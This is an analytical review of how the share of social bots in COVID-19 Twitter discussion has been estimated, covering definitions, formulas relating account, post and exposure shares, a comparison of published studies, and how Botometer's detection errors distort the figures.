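# Social Bots in COVID-19 Discussion on Twitter: How Large a Share Is Needed to Shift Public Attention

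## What counts as a bot, a bot share and public attention

A social bot is a social media account that posts, reposts or replies partly or wholly by software. Most research on bots concerns Twitter (now X), which for years let outsiders collect public posts in bulk for free. Before 2020, much of that work dealt with politics. When COVID-19 spread, researchers used the same tools to estimate the share of bots among accounts discussing the pandemic, and their estimates ranged from 4 to 60 percent. Simulations from 2019 and 2020 had suggested that bots might need to be only 2 to 10 percent of a debate's participants to tip it, and these figures soon appeared alongside the estimates of bot share.

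Shi, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Social Bots' Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies* that bots had written 9.27 percent of a sample of tweets with the hashtag #coronavirus. They also cite a simulation in which bots can dominate public opinion once they make up 5 to 10 percent of participants. Twitter seems to have already reached that range.

The 9.27 percent is a share of posts, while the simulation counts participants. This makes little difference here, because bots were also 9.15 percent of the accounts in the sample. A bigger difference is that collected tweets show only the accounts that tweeted, while simulations of this sort usually include people who say nothing. That is because they usually build on the spiral of silence, the theory that people who think they are in the minority stop speaking, which makes the minority look even smaller. If one silent reader followed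 the pandemic on Twitter for every person who tweeted about it, bots at 9 percent of the tweeting accounts would be under 5 percent of everyone present. The modeller also gives each simulated bot neighbours who hear it, whereas a real bot may have no readers.

### What makes an account a bot

Researchers disagree on how much automation makes an account a bot, and on whether automation is enough. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 103 papers and found that some counted any account run by an algorithm, others counted only accounts that imitate a person, and at least one defined bots as adversarial. Its own scheme classifies accounts by intent (malicious, neutral or benign) and by how closely they mimic human behaviour. Accounts that post headlines, weather reports or daily COVID-19 case counts from an official feed are benign and usually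 make no effort to look human. Spam accounts that repeat nearly identical messages are malicious but fool hardly anyone. People worry most about malicious accounts that convincingly pose as ordinary users and retweet one side of an argument to make it look popular.

A definition based on intent is hard to apply to thousands of accounts at once. The pandemic studies mostly relied on Botometer, an Indiana University tool that used more than a thousand features, such as the timing of posts, the language and the network of friends, to rate Twitter accounts from 0 (human-like) to 1 (bot-like). Researchers pick a cutoff, usually 0.5 or 0.7, and count every account above it as a bot. A high score does not reveal motive, and Shi and colleagues concede that they could not infer the intentions of the accounts they had labelled. A bot share therefore counts bots in the broad sense, including harmless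 feeds unless researchers have removed them.

Even under the broad definition, some accounts are hard to classify. Some have a human owner who schedules half the posts, and some people lend their login details to organisations that post on their behalf. Researchers often call these mixed accounts cyborgs. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, two of Botometer's makers, argued in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022) that any line between authentic and inauthentic accounts will misclassify some of them. They also pointed out that people use "fake account", "spam account" and "bot" interchangeably although the terms mean different things. This explains part of the disagreement over Twitter's totals. The company's figure of under 5 percent referred to fake and spam accounts, whereas *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) estimated that up to 15 percent of accounts were automated.

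Twitter's *bot or not* (2020) defined a bot as an automated account, "nothing more or less", and objected that outside detection tools misclassify enthusiastic people as bots. For example, someone who tweets a hundred times a day about the Super Bowl may simply love football. Twitter had an interest in low counts, but the objection is fair, since heavy posting is one of the habits that make an account look automated.

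Automation is also separate from coordination and deceit. Activists who agree to retweet the same message on the same evening are coordinating, openly and by hand. One person with a false name and a stolen photograph is deceiving others without software or accomplices. The case-count feed is automated but neither coordinated nor deceptive.

Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, measured how closely automation and coordination were related. They collected about 11 million tweets from 1.2 million users in the month before the vote, linked accounts that had retweeted the same tweets, and graded each community by how similarly its members behaved. These grades had almost no correlation with Botometer scores. The most tightly coordinated communities were small groups of campaigners, and only one of them, which opposed a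 tax known as the loan charge, had clearly higher bot scores. A count of bots will therefore miss a paid team of human posters, while counting coordinated accounts will include many sincere campaigners.

### How a tweet reached people

A tweet first reached its author's followers. A retweet passed it on to the retweeter's followers as well, so an obscure account could reach strangers. A reply appeared in the conversation under somebody else's tweet, so an account with no followers could still put a message in front of a celebrity's readers. People could also find tweets by searching for a keyword or hashtag.

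Followers did not see every tweet from the accounts they followed, though. According to *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems* (2026), Twitter originally showed these tweets chronologically and introduced an algorithmically ranked timeline in 2016. Twitter's 2023 description of the system said that for each visit it selected about 1,500 candidate tweets from hundreds of millions, then ranked them by the predicted chance that the user would like, retweet or reply. On average, half of the feed came from accounts the user did not follow. That proportion may not hold for 2020, but the ranked feed was already the default. Under any ranking of this kind, a tweet that seems unlikely to draw a reaction may never reach even its author's followers.

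Trending lists opened another route to public attention. Twitter told users in 2016 that its algorithm picked topics that were popular now, rather than those that had been popular for a while or every day, and that it tailored the list to each user's location and the accounts they followed. X describes the rule in nearly the same words today. A sudden burst of posts can therefore do more to get a topic listed than a larger but steady flow, and a listed hashtag reaches people who follow none of the accounts that used it.

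### Account share, post share and exposure share

The account share is the percentage of accounts in a discussion that are bots. The post share is the percentage of posts that come from bots, and the exposure share is the percentage of the posts people see that come from bots. Anyone with a set of tweets and a bot detector can estimate the account share and the post share. The exposure share depends on what appeared on people's screens, which only Twitter knew for most of the pandemic.

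The account share converts into the post share with one more piece of information, which is how much more often bots post than people do. Suppose a discussion has N accounts and a fraction b of them are bots. If the average person posts m times and the average bot r times as often, the bots write N × b × r × m posts and the people write N × (1 − b) × m. Dividing the bots' posts by the total makes N and m cancel:

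post share = br / (br + 1 − b)

When bots and people post equally often, r is 1 and bots' share of posts equals their share of accounts. When r is not 1, the two shares can differ widely. Duan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Agents in the Hybrid Media System*, labelled 8.98 percent of accounts as bots in a set of 1,657,551 COVID-19 tweets from March to May 2020. The average bot had posted 5.85 times and the average person 1.99 times, so r is about 2.94. Then br is 0.264 and 1 − b is 0.910, so bots' share of posts is 0.264 / (0.264 + 0.910), or about 22 percent.

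Elsewhere the gap between bots' share of accounts and their share of tweets has been much wider, and their share of tweets can also be the smaller of the two. *The Botization of Science?* (2023) examined Twitter users who mention scientific papers. In mathematics, bots were 1.7 percent of those users and produced 39.4 percent of the tweets, so by the formula the average bot tweeted about 38 times as often as the average person. In Slavic literature, bots were 5.21 percent of users but wrote only 0.51 percent of the tweets. Ranking the two fields by bots' share of accounts therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by bots' share of tweets.

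Sampling and the treatment of retweets also affect these numbers. A random sample of tweets is more likely to catch an account that posts constantly than one that posted once, so if bots post more than people, a sparse sample will overstate their share of accounts while leaving their share of posts about right. Duan and colleagues included retweets, which made up 75.4 percent of what the bots posted, so most "bot posts" in that study repeated somebody else's words. Shi and colleagues left out plain retweets. That is probably part of the reason the bots in their data posted barely more often than the people, and why the bots' share of posts was almost equal to their share of accounts.

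To get from posts to exposure, one needs the size of the audience. Belli, Yee and colleagues (2022), in *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline*, most of them Twitter employees, give the company's unit for it. A tweet earns an impression when at least half of it stays visible on a user's screen for half a second. As a simplification they assume that an author's impressions grow in proportion to the number of tweets multiplied by the number of followers. Let f be the average number of impressions per bot post divided by the average per human post. The same reasoning as before then gives:

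exposure share = brf / (brf + 1 − b)

With the numbers from Duan and colleagues, the exposure share depends heavily on f, as two invented values show. If a bot's post gets a tenth of the audience of a person's post, the exposure share is under 3 percent. If it gets three times the audience, the exposure share is about 46 percent. The account share is 8.98 percent in both cases, so we can learn very little about what people saw from the account share alone.

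Typical bots probably have a low f, because few people choose to follow them and people seldom respond to them. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) cites a breakdown of Twitter interactions in which 76 percent were between people, 19 percent were from bots to people, and only 3 percent were from people to bots. On those figures, bots started about a fifth of all interactions, but people directed fewer than one in twenty of their own at a bot. Interactions are only a rough measure of views, since people can read a post without responding, but the imbalance is large.

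A few bots, however, have big audiences. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* found that a small number of bots wrote a disproportionate amount of the content and together had an extensive follower reach. Exposure also varies greatly between people. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, researchers released test accounts that began with different political sources, and the partisan accounts came to follow more bot-like accounts than the centrist ones did. Yang and Menczer noted that talk about cryptocurrency shows more bot activity than talk about cats, and concluded that a platform-wide figure of 5 or 20 percent makes little difference to an individual user. An average exposure share of 3 percent could mean that everybody sees the occasional bot, or that most people see none and a small group sees them constantly.

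### Attention and opinion

Public attention means the topics people see, search for and talk about, as distinct from their opinions on those topics. Communication researchers use the term agenda setting for influence over which topics others treat as important. Duan and colleagues attribute this kind of influence to bots, arguing that they can make a topic seem more significant to citizens and journalists by reposting selected material, and that attention to one topic draws it away from others.

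Public attention to a topic can change even if opinions don't. If bots flooded Twitter with claims that hydroxychloroquine cured COVID-19 and thousands of people responded with mockery, the drug would get more attention even if nobody came to believe the claims. The spiral-of-silence simulations track which views people are willing to voice, and people can fall silent without changing their minds. A finding that bots "dominate" a debate in these simulations therefore describes the views people hear, and the simulated people's own opinions may not have changed.

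Measuring a shift in opinion requires asking people or watching what they do, such as whether they get vaccinated. A shift in attention leaves more traces. The most common measure is topic volume, the share of posts on a given day that concern a subject. Bots raise it by posting, so only the volume of human posts can show that people took up the subject. Trending lists have the same weakness, and they also spread attention, which makes them awkward as a measure of it. News coverage is further removed from the bots because an editor has to decide to run the story, although Duan and colleagues note that journalists read retweet counts as a sign of public interest. Google searches are further removed still, because a bot's posts on Twitter add to them only if they prompt people to look something up. All four measures also jump when a government announces a lockdown, with or without bots, so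 a rise that follows a burst of bot posts may be due entirely to the event that caused both.

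## Estimates of the bot share in pandemic Twitter

Nearly all estimates of the bot share in pandemic Twitter are based on running Botometer on tweets collected by keyword or hashtag, but the results range from about 4 to about 60 percent. *Country Image in COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) labelled as bots 4.09 percent of a sample of accounts that had tweeted in English about China. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University said in May 2020 that bots might make up 45 to 60 percent of the accounts discussing COVID-19.

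*Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* (Weng and Lin, 2022) reports a bot share of 29 percent for a week in May 2021, when interest surged in the theory that the virus had leaked from a Wuhan laboratory. *Social Bots' Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports 22 percent for a week in January 2022. In *Italian Twitter semantic network during the Covid-19 epidemic* (Mattei, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2021), bots wrote 3 to 4 percent of the tweets collected during Italy's first lockdown. Ozturan's thesis, *The COVID-19 Pandemic on the Turkish Twittersphere* (2022), covers only the most active Turkish accounts, about a tenth of which scored as bots.

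| Study | Sample | Dates | Language | Detector and cutoff | What was counted | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 195,201 tweets with #coronavirus, without plain retweets | 22 and 31 January, 11 March 2020 | English | Botometer, 0.5 | Accounts; tweets | 9.15%; 9.27% |
| Duan and colleagues | 1,657,551 tweets matching 181 keywords, with retweets | March to May 2020 | English | Botometer, 0.7 | Accounts; tweets | 8.98%; about 22% (calculated from posts per account) |
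| Chen and colleagues | 120,000 accounts that tweeted about China | 22 January to 21 May 2020 | English | Botometer, no cutoff given with the figure | Accounts | 4.09% |
| Mattei and colleagues | About 1.5 million tweets | 23 March to 23 April 2020 | Italian | Botometer, no cutoff given with the figure | Tweets | 3 to 4% |
| Ozturan | The 15,000 most active accounts | 12 February to 8 June 2020 | Turkish | Botometer, 0.5 | Accounts | About 10% |
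| Weng and Lin | 120,118 tweets, a 1% sample of a general COVID-19 collection | 23 to 29 May 2021 | English (text analysis) | Botometer, 0.5 | "Accounts", apparently tweets | 29% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 54,919 tweets on #COVID-19 | 16 to 22 January 2022 | English | Botometer, 0.5 | Accounts; tweets | 22%; 26.4% |
| Carnegie Mellon | More than 200 million tweets | January to May 2020 | Not stated | The group's own methods, no cutoff published | Accounts | 45 to 60% |

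### Accounts or tweets

Weng and Lin's 29 percent is almost certainly the bots' share of tweets, with each author counted once per tweet, although they describe it as a share of accounts. They write that Botometer rated 34,935 accounts as bots and 82,688 as human, and returned no score for 2,495. Those numbers add up to 120,118, which is the number of tweets in the sample. The retweet network they drew from the same data has only 100,113 accounts.

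The table's rise from 9 percent in spring 2020 to 29 percent a year later mixes two measures, since the first figure is a share of accounts and the second a share of tweets. Bots wrote about 22 percent of tweets in the data of Duan and colleagues, 29 percent in May 2021 and 26.4 percent in January 2022. Duan and colleagues also used a stricter cutoff than the other two studies, so even this smaller rise may not be real.

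Shi and colleagues are the exception, finding that bots wrote only about 9 percent of tweets. (They report 9.27 percent, but 18,497 bot tweets out of 195,201 is 9.48 percent.) They left out plain retweets, but that explains only a small part of the gap. In the data of Duan and colleagues, retweets made up 69.4 percent of people's posts and 75.4 percent of bots' posts. Excluding them lowers the bots' share of tweets from about 22 percent to about 19, still twice the share Shi and colleagues found. The rest of the gap may come from Shi and colleagues' use of a single hashtag, #coronavirus, or from the earlier dates of their data.

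Sparse sampling makes frequent posters look like a larger share of accounts than they are, and this can matter more than how a study treats retweets. Suppose 100 bots post about the pandemic 30 times each and 900 people post about it 10 times each. Bots are then 10 percent of accounts and write 25 percent of tweets. A random 1 percent sample of tweets includes at least one tweet from an account that posted n times with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 26 percent for a bot and just under 10 percent for a person. The sample will contain about 26 bots and 86 people, so bots will seem to be 23 percent of accounts, close to their share of tweets.

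Weng and Lin drew 1 percent of the tweets from each hour, so they would have overstated the bots' share of accounts even if they had counted each account once. Duan and colleagues describe their sample as about 0.01 percent of all COVID-19 tweets. That would imply more than 16 billion tweets in three months, or 180 million a day, so they probably meant a proportion of 0.01, or 1 percent. Either way, they sampled only a small fraction of the tweets, and the true share of bots among everyone who tweeted about the pandemic that spring was probably below their 8.98 percent.

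In Italy, bots seem to have posted less per account than people did. Mattei and colleagues grouped users into communities by whose tweets they retweeted, and found that the percentage of bots ranged from 4.1 in the right-wing community to 21.9 in the one around Forza Italia, Silvio Berlusconi's party. The Forza Italia community had only 430 members, so about 94 were bots. The community around newspapers and broadcasters had 5.3 percent bots among 117,798 members, or more than 6,000. Weighted by community size, bots made up about 5.3 percent of accounts, against 3 to 4 percent of tweets. For most of these communities, the bot share of accounts is larger than the share of tweets, the opposite of the English-language pattern.

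### Which accounts ended up in the samples

The choice of cutoff explains less of the spread than one might expect. When Duan and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.7 to 0.5, they counted 11,517 more bots, raising the bot share of accounts from 8.98 to 10.6 percent. The higher figure is close to the 9.15 percent that Shi and colleagues found at 0.5.

A third dataset gives a similar figure. Ferrara (2020), in *What Types of COVID-19 Conspiracies Are Populated by Twitter Bots?*, used 43.3 million English tweets from 21 January to 12 March 2020. Because mid-range bot scores are unreliable, Ferrara compared the highest-scoring tenth of accounts with the lowest-scoring tenth instead of choosing a cutoff. The size of the high-scoring group was therefore fixed by the method and is not an estimate of the bot share. The paper gives no such estimate, but it lists scores by percentile, and they pass 0.5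 between the 90th and 95th percentiles. A cutoff of 0.5 would have labelled roughly 5 to 10 percent of accounts as bots. Across three separate collections, the bot share among English-language accounts in the first months of the pandemic is about a tenth or a little less.

The reason Chen and colleagues got 4.09 percent is less clear. Their accounts had all tweeted about China, a subject that may have drawn in more ordinary people than others did. Excluding the 4,388 of the 120,000 accounts that were private and could not be scored only raises the figure to 4.24 percent. The missing cutoff is a likelier explanation, since a strict one could halve the result. The version of the detector may also have differed. Antenore, Camacho-Rodríguez and Panizzi (2021), in *A comparative study of Bot Detection techniques methods*, note that Botometer's third version was available only until the end of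 August 2020. The fourth combines several models, each specialised in a different kind of bot, so an account's score could depend on when a researcher looked it up.

#### Heated weeks

Shi and colleagues collected #coronavirus tweets on three dates. The proportion of bots was the same on the first two and only slightly higher on the third, 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. They collected 173,020 tweets that day, 22 times as many as on 22 January and nearly nine in ten of the tweets behind their overall figure. The data suggest that growth in the discussion did not greatly raise or lower the proportion of bots.

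In Italy, bot activity mostly rose and fell with that of other accounts, but it diverged on 14 and 17 April, when politicians were arguing over whether to take money from a European rescue fund. The bot share on a given day may therefore depend more on whether the debate is partisan than on how many people are tweeting.

The 29 percent bot share from May 2021 is usually cited in arguments about the lab leak, but it describes a week of general pandemic tweets. The bot share in the lab-leak discussion itself remains unknown. Weng and Lin chose the week because Google searches for "Wuhan lab" peaked then, but they sampled COVID-19 tweets of every kind. "Wuhan" occurs 3,903 times in the 120,118 tweets, compared with 8,806 times for "vaccine" and 4,606 for "India", which was then in the middle of a severe wave. Only one of the eight topics they identified concerns the origin of the virus, and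 the most retweeted accounts include an Indian news agency and the record label of the Korean band BTS.

#### The most active accounts

Ozturan scored the 15,000 busiest accounts in the Turkish data, which were 1 percent of active accounts and wrote a quarter of the tweets, or roughly 33 times as many per account as the rest. About 90 percent of them had bot scores below 0.5, which suggests that heavy posting is not a reliable sign of automation. The result fits Twitter's complaint that outsiders mistake enthusiastic users for bots, though the tool did not make that mistake very often here.

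The thesis is also only partly about the pandemic. Its keywords cover politics, religion, the economy, foreign countries and disinformation, and some are as general as "Friday", "game" and "Europe". The COVID-19 keywords brought in about 1.6 million of the 4.4 million tweets. The estimated bot share of a tenth therefore applies to busy Turkish accounts in the spring of 2020, whatever they were discussing.

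#### News organisations

Botometer is designed to detect automation, and news organisations automate many of their posts. Duan and colleagues removed 646 accounts belonging to influential news outlets before their analysis. Weng and Lin noticed that some news organisations and public figures scored above 0.5 but still counted them as bots.

Zhang and colleagues do not mention removing news accounts, and their follower counts suggest that they labelled many of them as bots. They report that the average bot had 629,052 followers and the average person 3,788. The bot average cannot be quite right, because across 10,098 bots it would mean about 6.4 billion followers, counting a person once for every bot they follow. Only one bot had more than ten million, so more than 600 others would have needed close to ten million each. The most common range for bots was 1,000 to 5,000 followers. Perhaps the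 average counts an account again for each tweet, which would give heavy weight to broadcasters that tweet often.

An account with more than ten million followers is very unlikely to be a spam bot. The bots' profiles often contain words such as "news" and "world", and most use an organisation's logo as their picture. Many of these accounts may really have been news organisations, which is a simpler explanation than Zhang and colleagues' view that the profiles are a disguise. If so, the 22 percent figure is a fair estimate of the share of accounts that automate their posts, but not of the share that pretend to be people.

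#### Accounts that had already gone

The counts miss bots that Twitter caught quickly, which biases the estimates downward. Botometer cannot score a suspended account, and researchers who download old tweets by their identifiers cannot retrieve those that have since disappeared. Zhang and colleagues limited their collection to seven days partly for this reason, while Weng and Lin worked from identifiers in an archive. The effect was probably small in early 2020, since Ferrara found that Twitter had suspended only about 2 percent of the accounts with the highest scores, no more than among those with the lowest. Accounts with middling scores were the most likely to have disappeared.

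### The Carnegie Mellon claim

On 20 May 2020 Carnegie Mellon University issued a news release about research by Kathleen Carley, who led a disinformation research centre there. The headline said that nearly half of the Twitter accounts discussing "reopening America", the campaign to end stay-at-home orders, might be bots. Carley's group had collected more than 200 million tweets about the coronavirus since January. According to the release, bots made up 82 percent of the 50 most influential retweeters and 62 percent of the top 1,000, and bot activity was up to twice what the group had expected based on earlier disasters and elections.

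Within two days, reports based on the same research gave the bot share of accounts discussing reopening, of accounts discussing the pandemic, and of tweets. NPR, the American public radio network, reported that nearly half of the accounts tweeting about the coronavirus were likely bots, and then that about 45 percent of the tweets came from accounts that behaved like bots. *MIT Technology Review* gave the range that people still quote, 45 to 60 percent of the accounts discussing COVID-19, compared with a usual 10 to 20 percent. In the data of Duan and colleagues, the bot share of accounts discussing the pandemic and the bot share of tweets differ by a factor of more than two.

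The figures are also hard to reconcile. An increase from 10 to 20 percent up to 45 to 60 percent is more than a doubling at any point in those ranges, although "activity" in the release may have meant something other than the number of accounts. The release attributed 66 percent of tweets about reopening to accounts that were possibly humans with bot assistants and 34 percent to accounts that were definitely bots. These add up to 100 percent, which would leave no tweets from ordinary people. Presumably the percentages cover only tweets from suspect accounts, in which case they don't show what share of the reopening debate came from those accounts.

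The release came without a paper, so outsiders could not see which keywords the group had used, how it had drawn the accounts, whether retweets counted, or what score made an account a bot. The claim about top retweeters is especially hard to judge without these details, because the release listed tweeting more often than a human could as one sign of a bot, and a ranking by activity naturally puts accounts with that sign near the top. The missing details don't prove the figure wrong, but they meant that nobody could reproduce it. The claim still soon entered the research literature. Shi and colleagues cited the doubling of bot activity that November, although their own estimate was about a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's lower figure.

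A narrower wording of the finding describes the accounts as "more than 50% likely to be bots". Headlines reported the share of accounts that are probably bots as if it were the share that are bots, but the two can differ. If 45 percent of accounts each have at least an even chance of being a bot, and those chances are accurate, the expected number of bots among them could be as low as half, or 22.5 percent of all accounts. If the figure is 60 percent, the minimum is 30 percent. Some accounts below the 50 percent threshold will also be bots, so the true share could be higher.

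Twitter's published answer was the post *bot or not*, from the same week, which objected that outside tools mistake keen human users for bots. That objection applies to such counts in general. Twitter was better placed than anyone to test this particular count because it could see the IP addresses behind each account, which Ferrara points out it did not give to researchers.

Among the estimates whose samples can be inspected, the highest are 29 percent of tweets and 22 percent of accounts, and both seem to include news organisations. The Carnegie Mellon range is about twice as high and has the least evidence behind it, so it should not be used as the upper end of a range whose lower end is a documented estimate.

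### What bots talked about

The best-known finding about the content of bot tweets is that they promoted conspiracy theories. Ferrara compared the ten most frequent three-word phrases from accounts with high and low bot scores, looking for phrases that appeared in only one group's top ten. Some of those from high-scoring accounts referred to QAnon, a far-right theory about a secret plot against Donald Trump, and to Infowars, a conspiracy website. Low-scoring accounts wrote about public health, at first with words such as "Wuhan" and "China" and later with hashtags such as #WashYourHands and #FlattenTheCurve. The Infowars phrases peaked on 12 February 2020 and the QAnon phrases in the days after, which Ferrara considers a possible sign of coordination. Both peaks came during a lull between two bursts of human interest, one when the virus reached the United States and the other after the first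 deaths there.

The method exaggerates the contrast because it discards the phrases both groups used most. Two groups that shared nine favourite phrases would appear to differ completely. The conspiracy accounts were also few. Ferrara's check of who posted these phrases covers 1,803 of the more than 80,000 high-scoring accounts. Nine of the 1,803 were verified, meaning that Twitter had confirmed who owned them, compared with 215 of the 1,037 low-scoring accounts in the same check. The paper reports a ratio of 414 to 1, but it gives the high-scoring share as 0.05 percent when nine in 1,803 is 0.5 percent. The correct ratio is about 42 to 1, so low-scoring accounts were still much more likely to be verified.

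Other high-scoring accounts in the same data were news bots that posted headlines with a link steadily throughout the period. Across all high-scoring accounts, 80 percent of tweets were retweets, compared with 62 percent for low-scoring accounts, and fewer than 2 percent were replies. The two groups had the same number of accounts, but the high scorers posted fewer English tweets (671,774) than the low scorers (756,940).

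Studies that compared every topic, including those that bots and people shared, found bots somewhat more political than people. Duan and colleagues used a statistical model to sort tweets and news stories into 50 topics, so the average topic takes up 2 percent of the text. The share of text blaming China was 2.2 percentage points higher for bots than for people, and the share about the failures of Trump's response was 0.9 points higher. These topics appeal to opposite sides of American politics, which makes it unlikely that a single campaign was behind the bots. Misinformation about hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump promoted, was also half a point more common among bots.

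Chen and colleagues found a larger gap in tweets about China. Politics, which they defined to include human rights and the political system, came up in 27.0 percent of the bots' tweets and 17.3 percent of other users'. The two groups were within half a percentage point of each other on foreign affairs, the epidemic situation and racism. Overall, about 54 percent of the bots' judgements were negative, compared with 50 percent of other users'.

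In the #coronavirus tweets, bots and people also expressed the same overall sentiment, favourable or unfavourable, on almost every topic, but the bots usually used weaker emotional language. The gap was wide for tweets about confirmed cases and deaths, where Shi and colleagues scored emotional intensity at 1.13 for bots and 1.69 for people. This would make sense if many of the bots were posting case counts. Relative to people, bots were most active on the economy in January and on disruption to daily life in March. They were early to tweet about the economy, and the ratio of bot tweets to human tweets fell as more people took up the subject.

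By January 2022 the bots in Zhang and colleagues' sample were mostly reporting numbers. Their frequent words included "case", "country", "analytics" and "USAFacts", the name of an organisation that publishes government statistics. People wrote about treatment, travel, money and a "convoy", probably the Canadian truck drivers who were setting out to protest against vaccine rules. Many bot tweets were nearly identical, reporting the growth in cases for one region after another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bots posed as objective news publishers to manipulate politics. Yet they also say that such accounts are very hard to tell from real official ones, and a feed of case counts would look the same in their data whether a health agency or an impostor ran it.

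## How detection errors change the estimated share

The accounts that Botometer scored above a cutoff include some people and leave out some bots, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. When bots are rare, even a modest false alarm rate can mean that most of the counted accounts are people.

### From an account to a score

Botometer came out in May 2014 as BotOrNot, and it had handled more than a million requests by the time Davis, Varol and colleagues described it in *BotOrNot* (2016). Its makers started with accounts already labelled as bot or human. Some of the bots were fake followers that researchers had bought from vendors, others were spammers caught by decoy accounts, and people had identified many more by reviewing profiles by hand. The humans included celebrities. A learning algorithm then searched for patterns that separated the two groups.

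To score a new account, the software downloaded its recent tweets, computed about a thousand features, and ran them through a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the account follows far more people than follow it, and ends in "bot" or "human". In the first two versions, the score was the fraction of trees that ended in "bot", as Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), several of whom built the tool, explain in *Social Bots*.

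Many users took a score of 0.6 to mean a 60 percent chance that the account was a bot, which it did not. In version 3 the makers rescaled the scores so that they could serve as probabilities. But the rescaling treated bots as roughly as common as people, as Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) point out in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. The makers therefore added a second number, the complete automation probability, which assumes that 15 percent of accounts are bots and applies Bayes' rule:

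P(bot | score) = 0.15 × P(score | bot) / [0.15 × P(score | bot) + 0.85 × P(score | human)]

Suppose a score is four times as common among bots as among people. If 15 percent of accounts are bots, the share used in the formula, an account with that score has a 41 percent chance of being a bot. If only 5 percent are bots, the chance is 17 percent. The probability for one account therefore depends on how common bots are, which is what the pandemic researchers wanted to find out. The 15 percent figure is the upper end of an estimate from an earlier version of Botometer.

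Elmas (2026) analysed Botometer's logs in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* and reports that most researchers used the ordinary score, which never had an official cutoff. Duan and colleagues chose 0.7 because they would rather miss bots than mislabel people as bots. Only 1.6 percent of their accounts scored between 0.5 and 0.7, so the estimate is stable between those cutoffs. It may still be inaccurate, because a person who scores 0.9 counts as a bot at either one. Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single tweet got a score close to the maximum.

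### Why high accuracy can still give a wrong share

Weng and Lin defended their use of Botometer partly by citing its AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.99 is excellent, but it applies to accounts much like those in the training data.

When Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on one labelled collection and tested them on another, many of the AUCs were much lower. Some fell below 0.5, meaning that the classifier tended to score people above bots, probably because the two collections had contradictory labels. Classifiers also do worse on accounts that tweet in other languages and on bots that behave in new ways. The specialised models in version 4 reduced these errors, but its developers say the problem remains.

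The AUC also takes no account of how rare bots are. A share estimate depends on this and on two error rates. The sensitivity is the proportion of bots that the tool flags, and the false positive rate is the proportion of people that it flags. Then:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose 5 percent of accounts are bots, and the tool catches 80 percent of bots but also flags 10 percent of people. The flagged bots make up 4 percent of all accounts (0.80 × 0.05), and the flagged people make up 9.5 percent (0.10 × 0.95). The estimated bot share is therefore 13.5 percent, nearly three times the true share, and about 70 percent of the flagged accounts belong to people.

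Anyone who knows the two error rates can reverse the calculation:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

With the same numbers, this gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 5 percent again. The early English-language studies found an observed share of about 9 percent. If the tool wrongly flags 9 percent of people, the numerator is zero and there may be no bots. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of people and catches 80 percent of bots, the true share is also about 9 percent.

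Error rates vary widely between sets of accounts. Antenore and colleagues tested Botometer's third version, with a cutoff of 0.3, on six collections of accounts with known labels. The last column of the table shows what share Botometer would have flagged if 5 percent of each collection had been bots, calculated by applying the formula to their results.

| Labelled accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Observed share if 5% are bots |
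|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots and verified people | 68.5% | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Politicians and known bots | 57.2% | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Accounts active around the 2018 US midterm elections | 90.5% | 8.8% | 12.9% |
| Accounts drawn from four follower-count groups | 34.1% | 12.0% | 13.1% |
| Accounts that retweeted in June 2018 | 37.7% | 21.2% | 22.0% |
| Accounts that posted about stocks in 2017 | 92.7% | 52.0% | 54.0% |

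The results range from 5 to 54 percent, almost as widely as the published pandemic estimates, even though the tool, the cutoff and the true share stay the same. The stock accounts are an extreme case. At the higher cutoffs used in the pandemic studies, the tool would have wrongly flagged fewer people as bots, but it would also have detected fewer bots.

The midterm collection is the most instructive because its mix of accounts is closest to real life. It has 37 bots and 7,416 people, so bots make up 0.5 percent of accounts. Botometer caught nine in ten of the bots, but it also flagged so many people that only about one in twenty flagged accounts was a bot. Counting every flagged account as a bot would have given an estimated share of about 9 percent.

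#### Strict cutoffs

A high cutoff can make the estimated share too low. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, used Botometer to score 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The accounts were mostly politicians, openly declared bots and accounts from Botometer's own training data, so the tool should have done well. They then resampled the accounts so that 15 percent were bots and used a cutoff of 0.76 from an earlier study of German elections. Of the flagged accounts, 41 percent belonged to people, but the tool missed about 80 percent of the bots. Those figures imply an observed share of only about 5 percent, a third of the true one.

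They also imply a false positive rate of about 2.5 percent. Duan and colleagues used a similar cutoff and observed a bot share of 9 percent. If the same error rates applied to their data, the true share would be about 37 percent. With the error rates from the midterm accounts, it would be 0.2 percent. Neither figure is a serious estimate, since the accounts, the cutoffs and the version of Botometer all differ. The gap between them shows why error rates from one sample cannot be used to correct an estimate from another.

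As long as Botometer flags bots at a higher rate than people, its false positive rate cannot be higher than the observed share. *Experts and authorities receive disproportionate attention on Twitter during the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) used Botometer's third version with a cutoff of 0.25 on the complete automation probability, and flagged 3.3 percent of 5,000 accounts. The false positive rate in that sample was therefore at most 3.3 percent. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's results for the same score and cutoff imply a rate of about 4.2 percent, which is too high for this sample.

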